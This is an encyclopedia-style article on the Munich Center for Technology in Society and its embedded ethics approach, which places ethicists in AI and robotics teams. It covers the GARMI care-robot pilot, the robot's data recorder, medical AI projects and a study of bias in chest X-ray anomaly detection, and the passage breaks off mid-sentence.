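# The Munich Center for Technology in Society and the Embedded Ethics Approach to AI Development

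## The Munich center and the proposal to put ethicists in development teams, 2012 to 2022

Embedded ethics is a way of developing artificial intelligence (AI) and robots in which ethicists and social scientists work inside the technical team from the start. They meet the developers regularly, look for ethical and social problems, and help deal with them while the design can still change.

A group centred on the Technical University of Munich (TUM) proposed embedded ethics in July 2020, in a three-page comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A longer paper on medical AI followed in January 2022 and contains most of the practical guidance. Alena Buyx, professor of ethics in medicine and health technologies, came from TUM's Institute of History and Ethics in Medicine. Sami Haddadin directed the Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence. Ruth Müller, professor of science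 and technology policy, belonged to the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS). The MCTS was one of three TUM partners in the proposal, and most of its work was on other subjects.

### The Munich Center for Technology in Society

The center dates from 2012, when TUM kept its title of "University of Excellence" in a national funding competition. Under the plan described in TUM (2012), sociologists, ethicists, philosophers, historians, political scientists, economists and media scholars would work there with engineers and natural scientists to study how technology and society affect each other. The center could offer its own master's courses and award doctorates. Klaus Mainzer was director in 2013, when TUM (2013) presented early research, including a project on how to assess the risks of large sociotechnical undertakings.

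The center's field was science and technology studies (STS), the social-science study of how science and technology are made and how they and society shape each other. An STS researcher might spend months in a laboratory observing how engineers decide what a machine is for and who they imagine will use it. This close observation of development later became part of embedded ethics.

In October 2021, TUM merged the MCTS with the faculties for governance and educational sciences to form the School of Social Sciences and Technology (TUM, 2021). The center's more than 70 researchers moved to the school's new Department of Science, Technology and Society. Müller's group therefore appears under the center's name in the early papers on embedded ethics and under the department's name in later ones.

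TUM also founded the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence within the MCTS, under Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics. Facebook helped to start the institute, and Quiñonero Candela (2019), a director of machine learning at the company, announced an initial grant of $7.5 million over five years. TUM (2019) said at the opening that the donation carried no conditions or expectations.

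The German news site Netzpolitik, in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, called the funding successful marketing for Facebook. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies use ethics work to hold off regulation, though she said she knew too little about the Munich institute to judge it. Lütge replied that the institute was free to spend the money on any research. The Bavarian science ministry accepted TUM's assurances and raised no objection, but it had not seen the text of the contract, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019).

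The embedded ethics pilot was a care-robot project named Responsible Robotics. According to TUM's *RR-AI*, its money came from a different funder, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), which belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. In bidt's *Embedding ethics into every step of emerging technologies*, the project team itself advised some caution about "tech ethics" money from the industry under scrutiny.

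### The proposal of 2020

*An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020) is a comment by eight authors, including Buyx, Haddadin and Müller. They defined embedded ethics as a practice of "integrating the consideration of social, ethical and legal issues" into the whole of development, as quoted in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024). The integration was to be deep, collaborative and interdisciplinary.

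Buyx described the approach more concretely a month later, in TUM's *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development* (2020). Ethicists join the AI team "from day one", attend its meetings, make their colleagues more alert to ethical questions, and raise and analyse particular problems themselves. Buyx's example was an open-plan apartment that suited robots better than the older people who would live in it. Buyx said that committees everywhere agreed health technology needed more ethics, but that engineers had few concrete solutions to work with.

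The approach draws mainly on applied ethics and STS. From applied ethics it takes the use of ethical theory to work out which course of action has the best reasons behind it in a particular case. From STS it takes the empirical study of the people who build a technology and the settings in which they build it. The Munich group divided its work the same way, with the ethicists considering matters such as human agency and moral responsibility and the MCTS researchers studying how knowledge, technology and politics affect one another. The group later renamed the approach "embedded ethics and social science", which Breuer and colleagues call more accurate because the two kinds of analysis count equally.

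Others use the older term differently from the Munich authors. It can mean teaching ethics inside computer science courses, as at Harvard, or writing moral principles directly into an algorithm.

### The argument

The case for embedding begins with the many AI ethics guidelines published in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

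The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted information about the use of data, the limits of a system or its possible impact. Jobin and colleagues found similar differences over why a principle mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. Only three documents were meant specifically for developers or designers, though many others were meant for an organisation's own members or for several groups at once.

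Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why a longer list of principles would not help. Reasonable people hold conflicting views of what words such as "fairness" and "dignity" mean. A company, a regulator and a campaign group can all endorse fairness and still want different systems. The disagreement becomes apparent only when somebody has to turn the principle into a norm for a particular use, and then the norm into a technical requirement. Each step needs its own justification, because agreement on the principle does not imply agreement on the requirement. In practice, developers take these steps as they see fit.

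Medicine also works with broad principles, and with more success. Mittelstadt attributed this to four things that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in that person's interest. Private developers and their employers owe theirs mainly to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history, with detailed norms of good conduct that the profession has revised after its failures.
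- It has tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics review committees and the study of difficult cases.
- Law and professional bodies can hold a practitioner to account.

Buyx's group adopted this diagnosis. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) added that legislation would not remove the difficulty. Hospitals are heavily regulated, but clinicians still face moral questions that the rules don't answer.

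The next premise is that even willing developers may not know how to apply an unfamiliar ethical principle, because they come from many disciplines, most of which include no systematic training in ethics. Universities have begun to add ethics to technical degrees, which the Munich authors welcomed but doubted would be enough. Proficiency in ethics takes intensive study and a range of methods, and few people will become experts in both fields unless curricula change drastically. Fiske, Tigard and colleagues made the same point later in 2020 in *Embedded Ethics Could Help Implement the Pipeline Model Framework for Machine Learning*. The premise is plausible, but neither paper supports it by measuring what developers can do with or without an ethics course.

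Ethics review also tends to come late. Developers settle much of what a product will be during design, but an ethics committee often sees a medical AI system only when the developers want to test it in a clinical trial, after significant parts of the work are finished. Analysis after release comes even later. Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) write in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* that people can address a problem only once they have identified it, but by the time they identify it in use, the technology may already have done harm. McLennan and colleagues cite an algorithm that affected millions of patients before researchers found significant racial bias in it.

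The group concluded from this that someone trained in ethics should be in the team from the planning stage onward. This conclusion also assumes that the ethicist will notice what the developers miss and that the team will act on it. The 2022 paper contains no results from the Munich pilot on either assumption. Embedding also only partly answers Mittelstadt's complaint. It provides a method for putting principles into practice, but it does not give anyone a legal duty toward users or the power to punish a company. Buyx conceded in the 2020 interview that embedded ethics would not make AI ethical by itself and that laws and codes of conduct would also be needed.

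### How the model works

McLennan and colleagues condensed their advice in 2022 into nine points under four headings.

| Heading | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Aims | 1. Anticipate, identify and address ethical issues that arise during development. 2. Work on them with the development team in an ongoing, repeated process. |
| Integration | 3. Hold regular exchanges, formal or informal, between ethicists and technical members. |
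| Practice | 4. Make clear which theoretical frameworks the analysis uses. 5. Justify the frameworks and the resulting positions by the goals of the project. 6. Establish at the beginning how the team makes decisions. 7. Look for ways to make the analysis transparent within the limits of confidentiality and intellectual property. |
| Expertise and training | 8. Bring expertise in ethical analysis, proficiency in applied settings and a basic understanding of the technology and its clinical field. 9. Create opportunities, before and during the project, for participants to learn what they need. |

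An "ethical issue" here is any uncertainty or disagreement about what the team ought to do, or about how to understand an ethical concept in relation to the technology. The disagreement may be within the team, in the scholarly literature or in society. Typical questions are who will benefit from a device, whether the training data are biased, how a robot's appearance affects the people near it, and whether the machine will replace human workers. The authors want ethicists to raise such questions without assuming that technology is the best way to meet a given need.

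The proposal's "gold standard" is to have one or more ethicists as dedicated members of the team. If the project can't afford this, an ethicist who works elsewhere can regularly join development meetings, in person or online. One ethicist is often enough, but a large project with several organisations may need a group. In every case, the team should draw up a protocol at the start that sets out how often, where and with whom the exchanges take place, and should review it from time to time.

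The model rules out an ethicist on call. If developers ask for help only when they see a problem, they decide which problems get attention, and the proposal began from the worry that they lack the training to judge this. At regular meetings, the ethicist can hear about decisions that nobody else thought worth mentioning. McLennan and colleagues object just as firmly to calling in an ethicist after somebody has identified a harm, or in response to legal or social pressure. The robotics team was a little less strict on bidt's blog. It warned that brief consultations and checklists would miss important issues, but admitted that full embedding is expensive and that limited resources might force some projects to rely on outside consultation.

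The embedded ethics approach does not prescribe an ethical theory for the analysis, since the field has no agreed set of methods. The ethicist has to state which position the analysis relies on and why it suits the project. The analysis can lead to a single verdict or to a range of defensible options, from which the team then has to choose.

The paper allows two arrangements for making decisions when the ethicist and the developers disagree. The first follows clinical ethics in hospitals, where an adviser helps to think a case through but the clinician remains responsible. Here the lead developer would have the last word. In the second, team members share decisions more evenly. The paper does not say which is better, but asks each team to choose at the start and to design its own procedure for handling disagreements. It warns that in a steep hierarchy with a lot of money at stake, the people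 in charge may make vital decisions without much thought for ethics, or use the arrangement to shirk responsibility. It also notes that people in industry fear ethicists will delay development.

Confidentiality creates another tension, because an embedded ethicist has to respect trade secrets and intellectual property like any other colleague, yet the approach is meant to be open about how ethical decisions were made. McLennan and colleagues suggest a report on the analysis that stays within those limits. Ideally it would list the main ethical issues, the theoretical position, the reasoning behind the chosen course, the relevant disagreements and any unresolved questions, so that other developers could learn from the case. It is hard to guess how much of this a company would disclose, and the paper contains no finished example.

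The ethicist can be a sociologist, anthropologist or STS researcher rather than a philosopher, provided they have training in the ethical analysis of science, technology or medicine. For medical AI, they should also understand the general principles of machine learning and robot design and know something about the clinical field. The proposal includes internships and joint training programmes to prepare people for the role.

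### A precedent at Harvard

The 2022 paper's main precedent comes from biology. Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher and ethicist who also trained as a nurse, practises what she calls collaborative ethics at Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering. She has worked with the geneticist George Church since 2006 and formally joined the institute in 2019, according to the Wyss Institute's *Jeantine Lunshof on Collaborative Ethics*. She attends lab meetings, co-authors scientific papers and helps draft research protocols.

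Her questions change as a project matures. When it is only an idea, she asks what the technology is, which can be hard to answer if nothing like it has existed before. Researchers on one Wyss project, for instance, are trying to prolong a state between life and death so that patients can receive critical care. Later she asks whether the technology needs ethical analysis and, if so, which practical questions it raises. Her role shrinks as the project nears commercialisation and other professionals take over.

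Lunshof describes herself as a colleague and equal of the scientists rather than a member of a review board. She can advise them, but they make the final decisions. This corresponds to the first of the two arrangements in the Munich paper, in which the lead developer is in charge.

The case shows that a laboratory can work closely with an ethicist for many years and that scientists will consult one; her weekly office hour has lasted more than three hours. It is weaker evidence about results, because the account is her own, her employer published it, and she does not say which designs changed because of her. She also notes that most universities have no established post for a philosopher in a scientific lab, and that she could not help everyone at the institute if they all asked.

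### What the authors expected for medical AI

McLennan and colleagues thought the approach would apply to technology in general but chose medicine because patients are often vulnerable and mistakes can be serious. They claimed that it had three merits in medicine.

They argued that medical AI raises problems that other medical tools do not. A system may rely on correlations that nobody has spelled out, so doctors and even the developers struggle to predict its behaviour or to explain to a patient why it suggested a particular diagnosis. It may also make it unclear who is responsible for a clinical decision. An ethicist who knows both the clinic and the development team can tell the developers early on what patients and practitioners expect.

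The second merit is a reply to Mittelstadt. Medicine has the common aim and professional tradition that AI development as a whole lacks. Developers who work on a medical product with ethicists who know that tradition can borrow some of it, which makes the familiar principles usable as a starting point. This is the most interesting of the three claims, but it has limits, because a firm that builds diagnostic software may learn a hospital's values without taking on a doctor's duty to the patient.

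Last, embedding could begin at once, because a research group could take on an ethicist without waiting for new laws. Regulation specific to medical AI was still sparse in 2022, and existing guidelines often dealt with the use of a product, which was too late to affect its development.

The authors acknowledged several unresolved problems. AI developers compete on speed and, in companies, on profit, so they may disregard ethical advice that conflicts with either. The authors cited the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of the imbalance of power. They expected that enforcement, by law or through certification, would sometimes be necessary. They also did not know who would pay for embedded ethics. Public money could support pilots in universities, and in 2022 they hoped that companies might follow once they saw that early advice saved them from costly scandals.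 Embedded ethics also had no agreed standards of practice yet and few case studies from which to derive them.

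## The first trial, in a care-robot project, 2020 to 2024

The Munich group first tried embedded ethics on robots for older people. Buyx's example of the open-plan apartment came from TUM's research centre in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, where engineers were planning model apartments for residents to share with robots. Buyx told TUM in an interview that the layout came up at a joint meeting. The robots would have space to move because there were few doors or separate rooms, but residents were used to private spaces and might find the layout upsetting. The engineers had not explicitly considered this.

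A wall is easy to move on a drawing, so this was a good time to raise the problem. Buyx did not say who noticed it or whether the engineers changed the plan. The example therefore illustrates how embedding could work but is not evidence of a result.

### The host project and the embedded team

The host project was the Geriatronics Initiative, TUM's robotics programme for older people. It began in 2018, after the Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, announced a centre for healthcare robotics in Garmisch-Partenkirchen. According to TUM (2020), the money came from the Bavarian economics ministry and from LongLeif, a company that manages a foundation's funds on behalf of the municipality. The Initiative's flagship is GARMI, a humanoid service robot designed as a research platform for telemedicine, diagnosis, rehabilitation and emergency help. During the trial, 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers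 worked in the Initiative under six principal investigators.

Four university chairs or institutes jointly led the embedded project, Responsible Robotics: Müller's STS professorship, Buyx's medical ethics institute, Haddadin's Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MIRMI), and Iris Eisenberger's law professorship at the University of Vienna. Each supplied one or two researchers for the daily work. The team was large compared with many similar projects, which have a single embedded researcher.

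The main account of the trial is the 2024 paper by Breuer and colleagues, who took part in it. They emphasise that the team was financially independent. The bidt research institute split its grant equally and paid each partner separately, so none relied on another partner or the host project for money. But the separation was incomplete, because MIRMI ran the host project and was also a partner in the embedded one. The paper's funding statement also lists LongLeif alongside bidt without explaining what LongLeif paid for.

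The team included two roboticists from the Initiative, and the bidt grant paid for their time. They acted as go-betweens, since they knew the engineers and could explain each side's work to the other. The Responsible Robotics researchers met every week and held a larger meeting every quarter. They also attended the Initiative's planning meetings, where they presented their research and received comments. Much of this took place online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and laboratory visits became easier later.

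The team joined two years after the Initiative's launch and missed its formative stage, although the original proposal had called for embedding ethicists "from day one". Breuer and colleagues also saw an advantage in the timing, because the engineers were working on their first GARMI prototype and everyone could discuss a concrete machine while many design choices were still open. But a team that joins at the prototype stage has little say in whether to build a humanoid robot at all.

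### How the engineers pictured care

The embedded researchers began with what they call peer-to-peer interviews, in which the interviewer and the engineer talk as fellow academics who know the same working conditions, such as the strain of finishing a doctorate. The researchers use this common ground to build trust and encourage both people to reflect on their work.

Breuer, Braun and colleagues reported the results in *How Engineers' Imaginaries of Healthcare Shape Design and User Engagement* (2023). They interviewed 18 of the project's engineers in depth and observed the work. "Imaginaries" is an STS term for people's shared pictures of the world in which a technology will operate. The researchers studied how engineers imagined hospitals and care homes as places for robots, health workers as users, and care itself. These pictures can affect a design long before a user sees it. For instance,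 an engineer may think of bringing breakfast as a delivery task, while a nurse may also use the visit to check how a resident is doing.

The engineers learned about care partly by consulting health professionals and partly first-hand, for example through internships in nursing homes. But most of their contact with the field was meant to win "acceptance" for the robots. At a nursing school and with employees of a local care provider, the engineers showed films about the laboratory's research, stressed that the robot was nothing to fear, and taught people to operate a robot arm in a simulated remote examination. They also asked for feedback, but the main exercises were meant to calm fears they assumed the nurses had.

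The STS researchers and ethicists objected that such sessions put nurses in a passive role and taught the engineers little about nursing. They drew on an older STS criticism of the "deficit model", the idea that people resist a technology because they don't know enough about it. Engineers who attribute an objection to fear may overlook a practical reason for it.

The assumption about fear also seems to have been partly wrong. Breuer said in a TUM press release, published by Medical Xpress as *More transparency needed in human-robot interactions in nursing care, researchers say* (2024), that nursing was "much less averse to technology than is sometimes assumed". Nursing students hoped that robots would relieve them of burdensome documentation. Nursing researchers were more critical and asked whether robots would improve the lives of people in care. TUM gave no numbers for either group, and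 students who come to a robotics workshop may be unusually interested in robots.

The interviews changed how the embedded researchers saw their own task, though they did not directly change GARMI. The researchers had previously only observed the engineers' contact with nurses, but they now also began to criticise it and offer alternatives.

### Joint work with nurses and the public

The team started with small joint activities. In 2022 its STS researchers and ethicists shared a stand with an AI ethics organisation at automatica, an automation trade fair in Munich. It was the only stand there devoted to social and ethical questions. They asked companies what they did about ethics and found that it had a limited place in business practice. In 2023 all four disciplines taught a four-day course in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, in which 20 students from different subjects planned research projects on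 care robots. Breuer and colleagues admit that these activities did not significantly change how anyone did research. The activities were valuable because the researchers got to know one another, and the idea for a joint study of GARMI came out of the course.

The STS researchers then arranged a workshop, led by Stevienna de Saille, for three roboticists and three nursing experts. It used Lego Serious Play, a method in which participants build small models to express their ideas while they talk. The six imagined a future for healthcare robotics together. The models helped them set aside their professional habits of thought, and the conversation turned from technical details to the values that should guide a robot's design.

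The workshop directly addressed the problem with the acceptance sessions, because the nurses no longer had to respond to a finished idea. Breuer and colleagues say only that such engagements "planted seeds" for more openness among the roboticists. They do not trace any feature of GARMI to the workshop, and its six participants were too few to show what nurses in general want.

The more ambitious joint study examined how to design humanoid service robots more responsibly. It included scenario-based focus groups, a method that Braun, Breuer and colleagues (2022) had proposed for research on human-robot interaction in *"Embedded Ethics and Social Sciences" in HRI Research*. In these groups, a moderator presents a possible situation and asks a small group to discuss it. Researchers from all four disciplines took a course in the method and helped write the scenarios, which they based on the Initiative's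 current research. Each scenario intensified in steps so that the researchers could compare people's judgments as the situation changed. STS and law researchers then ran the sessions with health workers and members of the public.

Members of the public often abandoned the scenarios to talk about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work), superintelligence, or robots that would replace nurses entirely. The roboticists were disappointed because they had hoped for comments they could use in the design. Their STS colleagues considered the digressions a finding and attributed them to the influence of media stories on what people imagine.

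The explanation fits the talk of superintelligence better than it fits the worry about nurses. People may reasonably care more about whether a robot will replace human care than about how it hands over a glass of water. MIRMI evidently hears the same question elsewhere, since it denies in *The most frequently asked questions about Geriatronics and GARMI* that the robot will take care workers' jobs. The study was about robots that assist nurses, so participants had little room to challenge that premise. The sessions with health professionals were more useful for the design.

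### From accountability to a data recorder

The clearest result of the trial is a data recorder for GARMI. Breuer and colleagues describe how the idea took shape across the four disciplines:

1. The ethicists had begun with the philosophical concept of responsibility. The lawyers pointed to a more immediate question, which was who would have to answer for it if a humanoid robot hurt somebody.
2. To settle this after an incident, investigators would need to reconstruct what the robot and the people near it had done. That requires stored data, so the engineers proposed a recorder.
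3. The social scientists led the focus groups, from which the team developed a "relational" view of accountability. On this view, accountability is a relationship between people who may owe one another an explanation, including programmers, nurses, older users and investigators.
4. A log that only engineers can read would exclude most of these people. The team therefore required that non-experts should also be able to understand the record, and added a tool that displays it visually.

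In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (2023), Skerlj, Braun and colleagues derived four technical requirements from this work and implemented them in the recorder. They also designed it to help meet the European Union's rules on medical devices and data protection. It is meant to keep data secure, store as little of it as possible, and accurately record the robot's behaviour and its contact with people. After a rehabilitation session, for example, it can show the interaction in virtual, anonymised form.

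These aims conflict, because a complete record helps an investigator, but a resident may not want a robot to record what happens in a bedroom. In the TUM press release that Medical Xpress republished, Braun said that the team recorded "all interactions with the robot", which is hard to reconcile with storing as little as possible. Anonymised displays only reduce the problem, because staff in a small care home may easily guess who was involved.

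Robot researchers had already proposed an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, around 2017. By 2022, when Robohub published *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, they had built and tested several versions. GARMI's engineers might therefore have added a recorder without any ethicists in the team. The embedded researchers' more distinctive contribution was the requirement that nurses and older people be able to follow the record, though Breuer and colleagues report no test of whether they can.

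The recorder is also the only specific design feature that Breuer and colleagues credit to the collaboration. They say more generally that the collaboration shaped how the Initiative involved users and, ultimately, the design of its robots.

### Changes in the researchers

One of the project's aims was to change the developers' outlook. In their post for bidt, the team members wrote that an ethical sensitivity had to be embedded in the developers themselves, so that they would recognise ethical problems without waiting for an ethicist. A developer might notice, for example, that an extra component would make a robot too expensive for most of the people it could help. The team members also warned that some developers would be more interested than others and that technical deadlines would limit the time they could spend on such questions.

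According to Breuer and colleagues, the strongest effects were on the roboticists in Responsible Robotics. They learned to run focus groups and became more open to the concerns of nurses and other users. One said the work had required learning to explain robotics to people outside the field. Breuer and colleagues call this "tentative evidence" that training in another discipline's methods can change what a researcher pays attention to.

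The caution is justified because the two roboticists had paid time for the work and were presumably willing to do it, whereas most of the Initiative's engineers met the embedded team mainly in interviews and meetings. Breuer and colleagues also did not measure the engineers' attitudes before and after the trial or compare them with another robotics group. They were assessing their own project, although they included roboticists as well as ethicists and social scientists.

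The embedded researchers also learned to write for technical journals and conferences, and they realised that they had to understand nursing as well as robotics. Only the medical ethicists had much previous experience of healthcare.

Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Toward best practices in embedded ethics*, drew suggestions from the pilot for teams that want to integrate ethics and social science into technical work, and offered them as a "working taxonomy of best practices". The 2024 paper contains a further set of lessons:

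- Begin with short joint activities, which build trust and may lead to a larger study.
- Make sure that everyone learns about the field in which people will use the technology, through interviews, internships or focus groups.
- If the engineers consult users too narrowly, introduce formats in which users can contribute what they know.
- Be ready to switch between criticising the host project, adding skills it lacks and helping it reach its own goals.
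- Learn each other's methods by using them.

This is looser than the Munich group's 2022 guidance that teams should settle at the start how they would make decisions. In the pilot, members worked out their roles as they went along. That suited a friendly academic group, but Breuer and colleagues describe no case in which an ethicist opposed a design that the engineers wanted to keep. We can therefore learn little from the pilot about how embedding works when the two sides disagree about the product.

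The joint activities also took considerable time and effort, especially for doctoral students. The students found them harder to fit in as their doctorates progressed, because their degrees depended on work in their own disciplines. Breuer and colleagues conclude that universities should reward such work and fund it long enough for relationships to develop. They acknowledge that TUM was a privileged setting that already encouraged collaboration between engineers and social scientists.

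Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2024) made a broader case for the approach in *Embedded Ethics and the "Soft Impacts" of Technology*. Soft impacts are the qualitative effects of a technology, which developers can easily miss at first. One example is the loss of private space in the model apartments, since a floor plan can pass every safety test and still make a resident unhappy. Tigard and colleagues argued that attention to such effects may benefit developers as well as users. They accepted that only long-term studies could confirm this with much confidence, but thought the prospect of greater ethical sensitivity was already a reason for others to adopt embedded ethics. That prospect is a fair reason to run more trials, but a weaker one for making the approach standard practice, given its cost.

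### GARMI after the trial

Haddadin left TUM soon after the trial and was appointed vice president for research at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in October 2024, according to Al Khawaldeh's (2024) *MBZUAI researcher outlines AI's leap from digital to physical realm*. Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Sami Haddadin* lists Haddadin's TUM posts as ending in 2025. Lorenzo Masia took over as executive director of MIRMI. Alexander König took over Haddadin's chair in 2025 and now leads the geriatronics work with two other professors, according to MIRMI's *Three professors focus on the success of the Geriatronics Campus*.

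The change of leadership matters for embedded ethics because in 2020 Buyx had cited Haddadin's support as a reason TUM was well placed to try it. König's group presented a new GARMI in January 2026. TUM's *New robotic nursing assistant* (2026) credited roboticists and designers from the university's Munich Design Institute, but did not mention the data recorder or any ethicists or STS researchers. The recorder may still be in use, but nothing in the announcement indicates that embedded ethics had become a routine part of GARMI's development.

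The new robot has a mobile base, an extendable column with two arms, and a head with blinking eyes. The designers separated the robot's face from the screen on its chest, so a doctor on a video call no longer appears in place of the face. They also dressed the robot in loden, a traditional Alpine wool cloth, to make it seem warmer and more trustworthy. In several design workshops, carers, older people and doctors asked for a robot that was empathetic, competent and friendly.

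Acceptance was again an aim, as it had been in the sessions that the embedded researchers criticised, but workshop participants could influence the design before it was finished. A robot can look trustworthy without deserving trust, a problem that an embedded ethicist could have raised. In *Toward caring imaginaries in healthcare robotics*, Breuer and Müller continue to study how policymakers, engineers and nurses picture such machines.

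GARMI is still a research project. MIRMI has described it as a one-off that is not for sale, and has said it aims for first use in nursing care in six to ten years and in private homes much later. The Garmisch centre has test apartments, which it showed to officials from the Bavarian health ministry in February 2026, but the planned campus had not yet been built, according to MIRMI's *Insights into technologies for the future of care* (2026). In ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026), König did not expect the big breakthrough for humanoid robots before 2036. Until GARMI works in a care home, nobody can find out whether its recorder helps a nurse or resident establish what went wrong in an accident there.

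## Medical AI projects and the methods drawn from them, 2019 to 2026

During the care-robot trial, members of the Munich group also worked inside medical research projects. Willem and colleagues date the first pilot of the approach to 2019 and count seven projects since then, the robot trial and six medical ones. Their paper, published online in December 2024 and in the 2025 volume of *Science and Engineering Ethics*, presents a "toolbox" of methods drawn from all seven. The 2022 guidance by McLennan and colleagues had mostly left open how an embedded researcher should find problems.

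### The six medical projects

- DR-AI developed machine-learning tools for diagnosis in dermatology and radiology, with money from the German health ministry.
- INTERVENE, an international consortium, used genomic and other health data to develop polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of a disease from many genetic variants at once.
- NEUROTECH, a TUM network, develops sensors, models of neural circuits and individual treatments for depression, pain and the loss of working memory.
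- BIOMAP looked for biomarkers, or measurable biological signs, that could help doctors choose treatments for psoriasis and atopic dermatitis.
- METHAD built a program that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals.
- MedAIcine examines trust, bias and explainability in medical imaging. Its researchers joined a radiology laboratory at TUM and a dermatology project at the University of Augsburg.

The ethicists' position varied considerably across the six projects, so the projects were not repeated trials of one method. In INTERVENE and NEUROTECH, ethics was one work package in a large programme. METHAD had a team of four (two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor), and ethics was the subject of the software.

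### Three stages and nine tools

Willem and colleagues divide the work into three stages. In the first, while the team designs the project and applies for funding, the embedded researcher learns about the technology, works out who has a stake in it and reads what others have written about similar cases. The researcher and the rest of the team also agree on what the role includes.

During research and development, the researcher observes how the team makes decisions, and also reports problems to the team and negotiates changes with it. Some problems become apparent only at this stage. To weigh the options, the team can use "wide reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles, their judgements about particular cases and their background beliefs until these fit together.

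In the evaluation stage, the researcher checks what the team did about the problems and makes sure that its publications state the limitations. The results then go to engineers, doctors, policymakers and the public as well as to ethicists.

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | Find out whom the project involves or affects, and where their interests may clash |
| Literature review | Give the whole team a common knowledge of issues that others have already found |
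| Ethnographic observation | See where ethical issues arise in daily work and how people make the relevant decisions |
| Peer-to-peer interviews | Bring out the values and working conditions that guide the developers |
| Focus groups | Learn what the public, future users and outside experts think and need |
| Interviews with affected groups and outside stakeholders | Compare the ethical analysis with practical experience and find issues that the literature has missed |
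| Bias analysis | Check whether the data represent the intended users and whether important variables are missing |
| Workshops | Take findings back to the team and work out solutions |
| Joint publication | Reach technical and medical readers |

Projects combine these tools. In BIOMAP, for instance, the researchers first reviewed the literature and then interviewed patient representatives, scientists and people from the pharmaceutical industry. They are using the results to draft policy recommendations.

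The paper acknowledges that none of the nine tools is new. The approach is distinctive because researchers use the evidence they gather to advise the team at every stage on what it ought to do. The paper calls the tools "proven" but sets no standard for success and reports no tool that failed. Its examples show what a method can produce, but not how often it does so.

### Uneven errors in chest X-rays

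MedAIcine's radiology study examined unsupervised anomaly detection. Developers train such a model only on images from healthy people. The model then gives each new image an anomaly score, which increases the further the image falls outside the healthy range. Hospitals have plenty of normal X-rays to train on, and the method can detect rare diseases. But if the training images include few healthy women, the model may give healthy women high scores, causing false alarms.

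Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, measured this effect in three public collections of American chest X-rays. One has 371,110 images from a Boston hospital, another has 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and the third has 224,316 from Stanford. The researchers built training sets of constant size and varied the share of one group from 0% to 100%, by sex, by age (up to 31 against 61 and over) and, in the Boston data, by race. Half the images in each test set were healthy and half diseased. They repeated each experiment ten times and trained 1,560 models in total.

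They also needed a new measure. The usual one, AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. If researchers calculate it for each group separately, it can miss the problem, because a model may rank women correctly among themselves while scoring all of them higher than men. A hospital that uses one cut-off for everybody would then get more false alarms for women. Meissen and colleagues therefore compared the healthy members of one group with diseased patients from the whole population:

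sAUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR_P(FPR_s⁻¹(x)) dx

TPR_P is the share of all diseased images in the population P that score above a given threshold, and FPR_s is the share of healthy images in subgroup s that score above it. A value of 1 means every diseased image scores above every healthy image from the subgroup.

A group's score generally improved linearly with its share of the training data. From the scores at 0% and 100%, the researchers could estimate those in between with an average error of about 0.006. Even when half the NIH training images came from women, the score was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The fairest mix was 70% women in the Stanford data, 80% in the Boston data and 100% in the NIH data. The cause is uncertain, but some groups may be harder for the model to represent, or their diagnostic labels may contain more errors. Between black and white patients, by contrast, balanced data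 left no significant gap in the main model.

The researchers then looked at sex and age together in the Boston data, using a training set that roughly matched the hospital's patients. The gap between men and women was 0.042 among the young and 0.085 among the old. Old women were at a particular disadvantage, so a healthy old woman would be more likely to face unnecessary follow-up tests and worry. This may not hold elsewhere, because the team tested sex and age together only in Boston. In the other two collections, old patients had better results than young ones when the training data were balanced by age.

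Svenja Breuer, an STS researcher, helped plan the study, search the literature and interpret the results, while Felix Meissen, a computer scientist, ran the experiments. The paper points out that the data sets include no explanation of how the labels for sex and race were assigned, a typical STS concern. It is hard to tell how much of the study depended on embedding, because computer scientists had already found similar biases in other kinds of medical AI.

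The study gave developers a measure and a rule for choosing training data, but it did not repair the detectors it tested. The team published its code. Work on such models continued in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), which combined a bias analysis with a large comparison of detectors for brain scans and found that no method was best at every task.

### A program for clinical dilemmas

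In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues asked whether a program could advise on ethical cases, such as when the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop a promising but harsh chemotherapy. They started from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four widely used principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice. They left out justice because standards for distributing resources fairly differ between health systems.

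METHAD reaches a recommendation in four steps:

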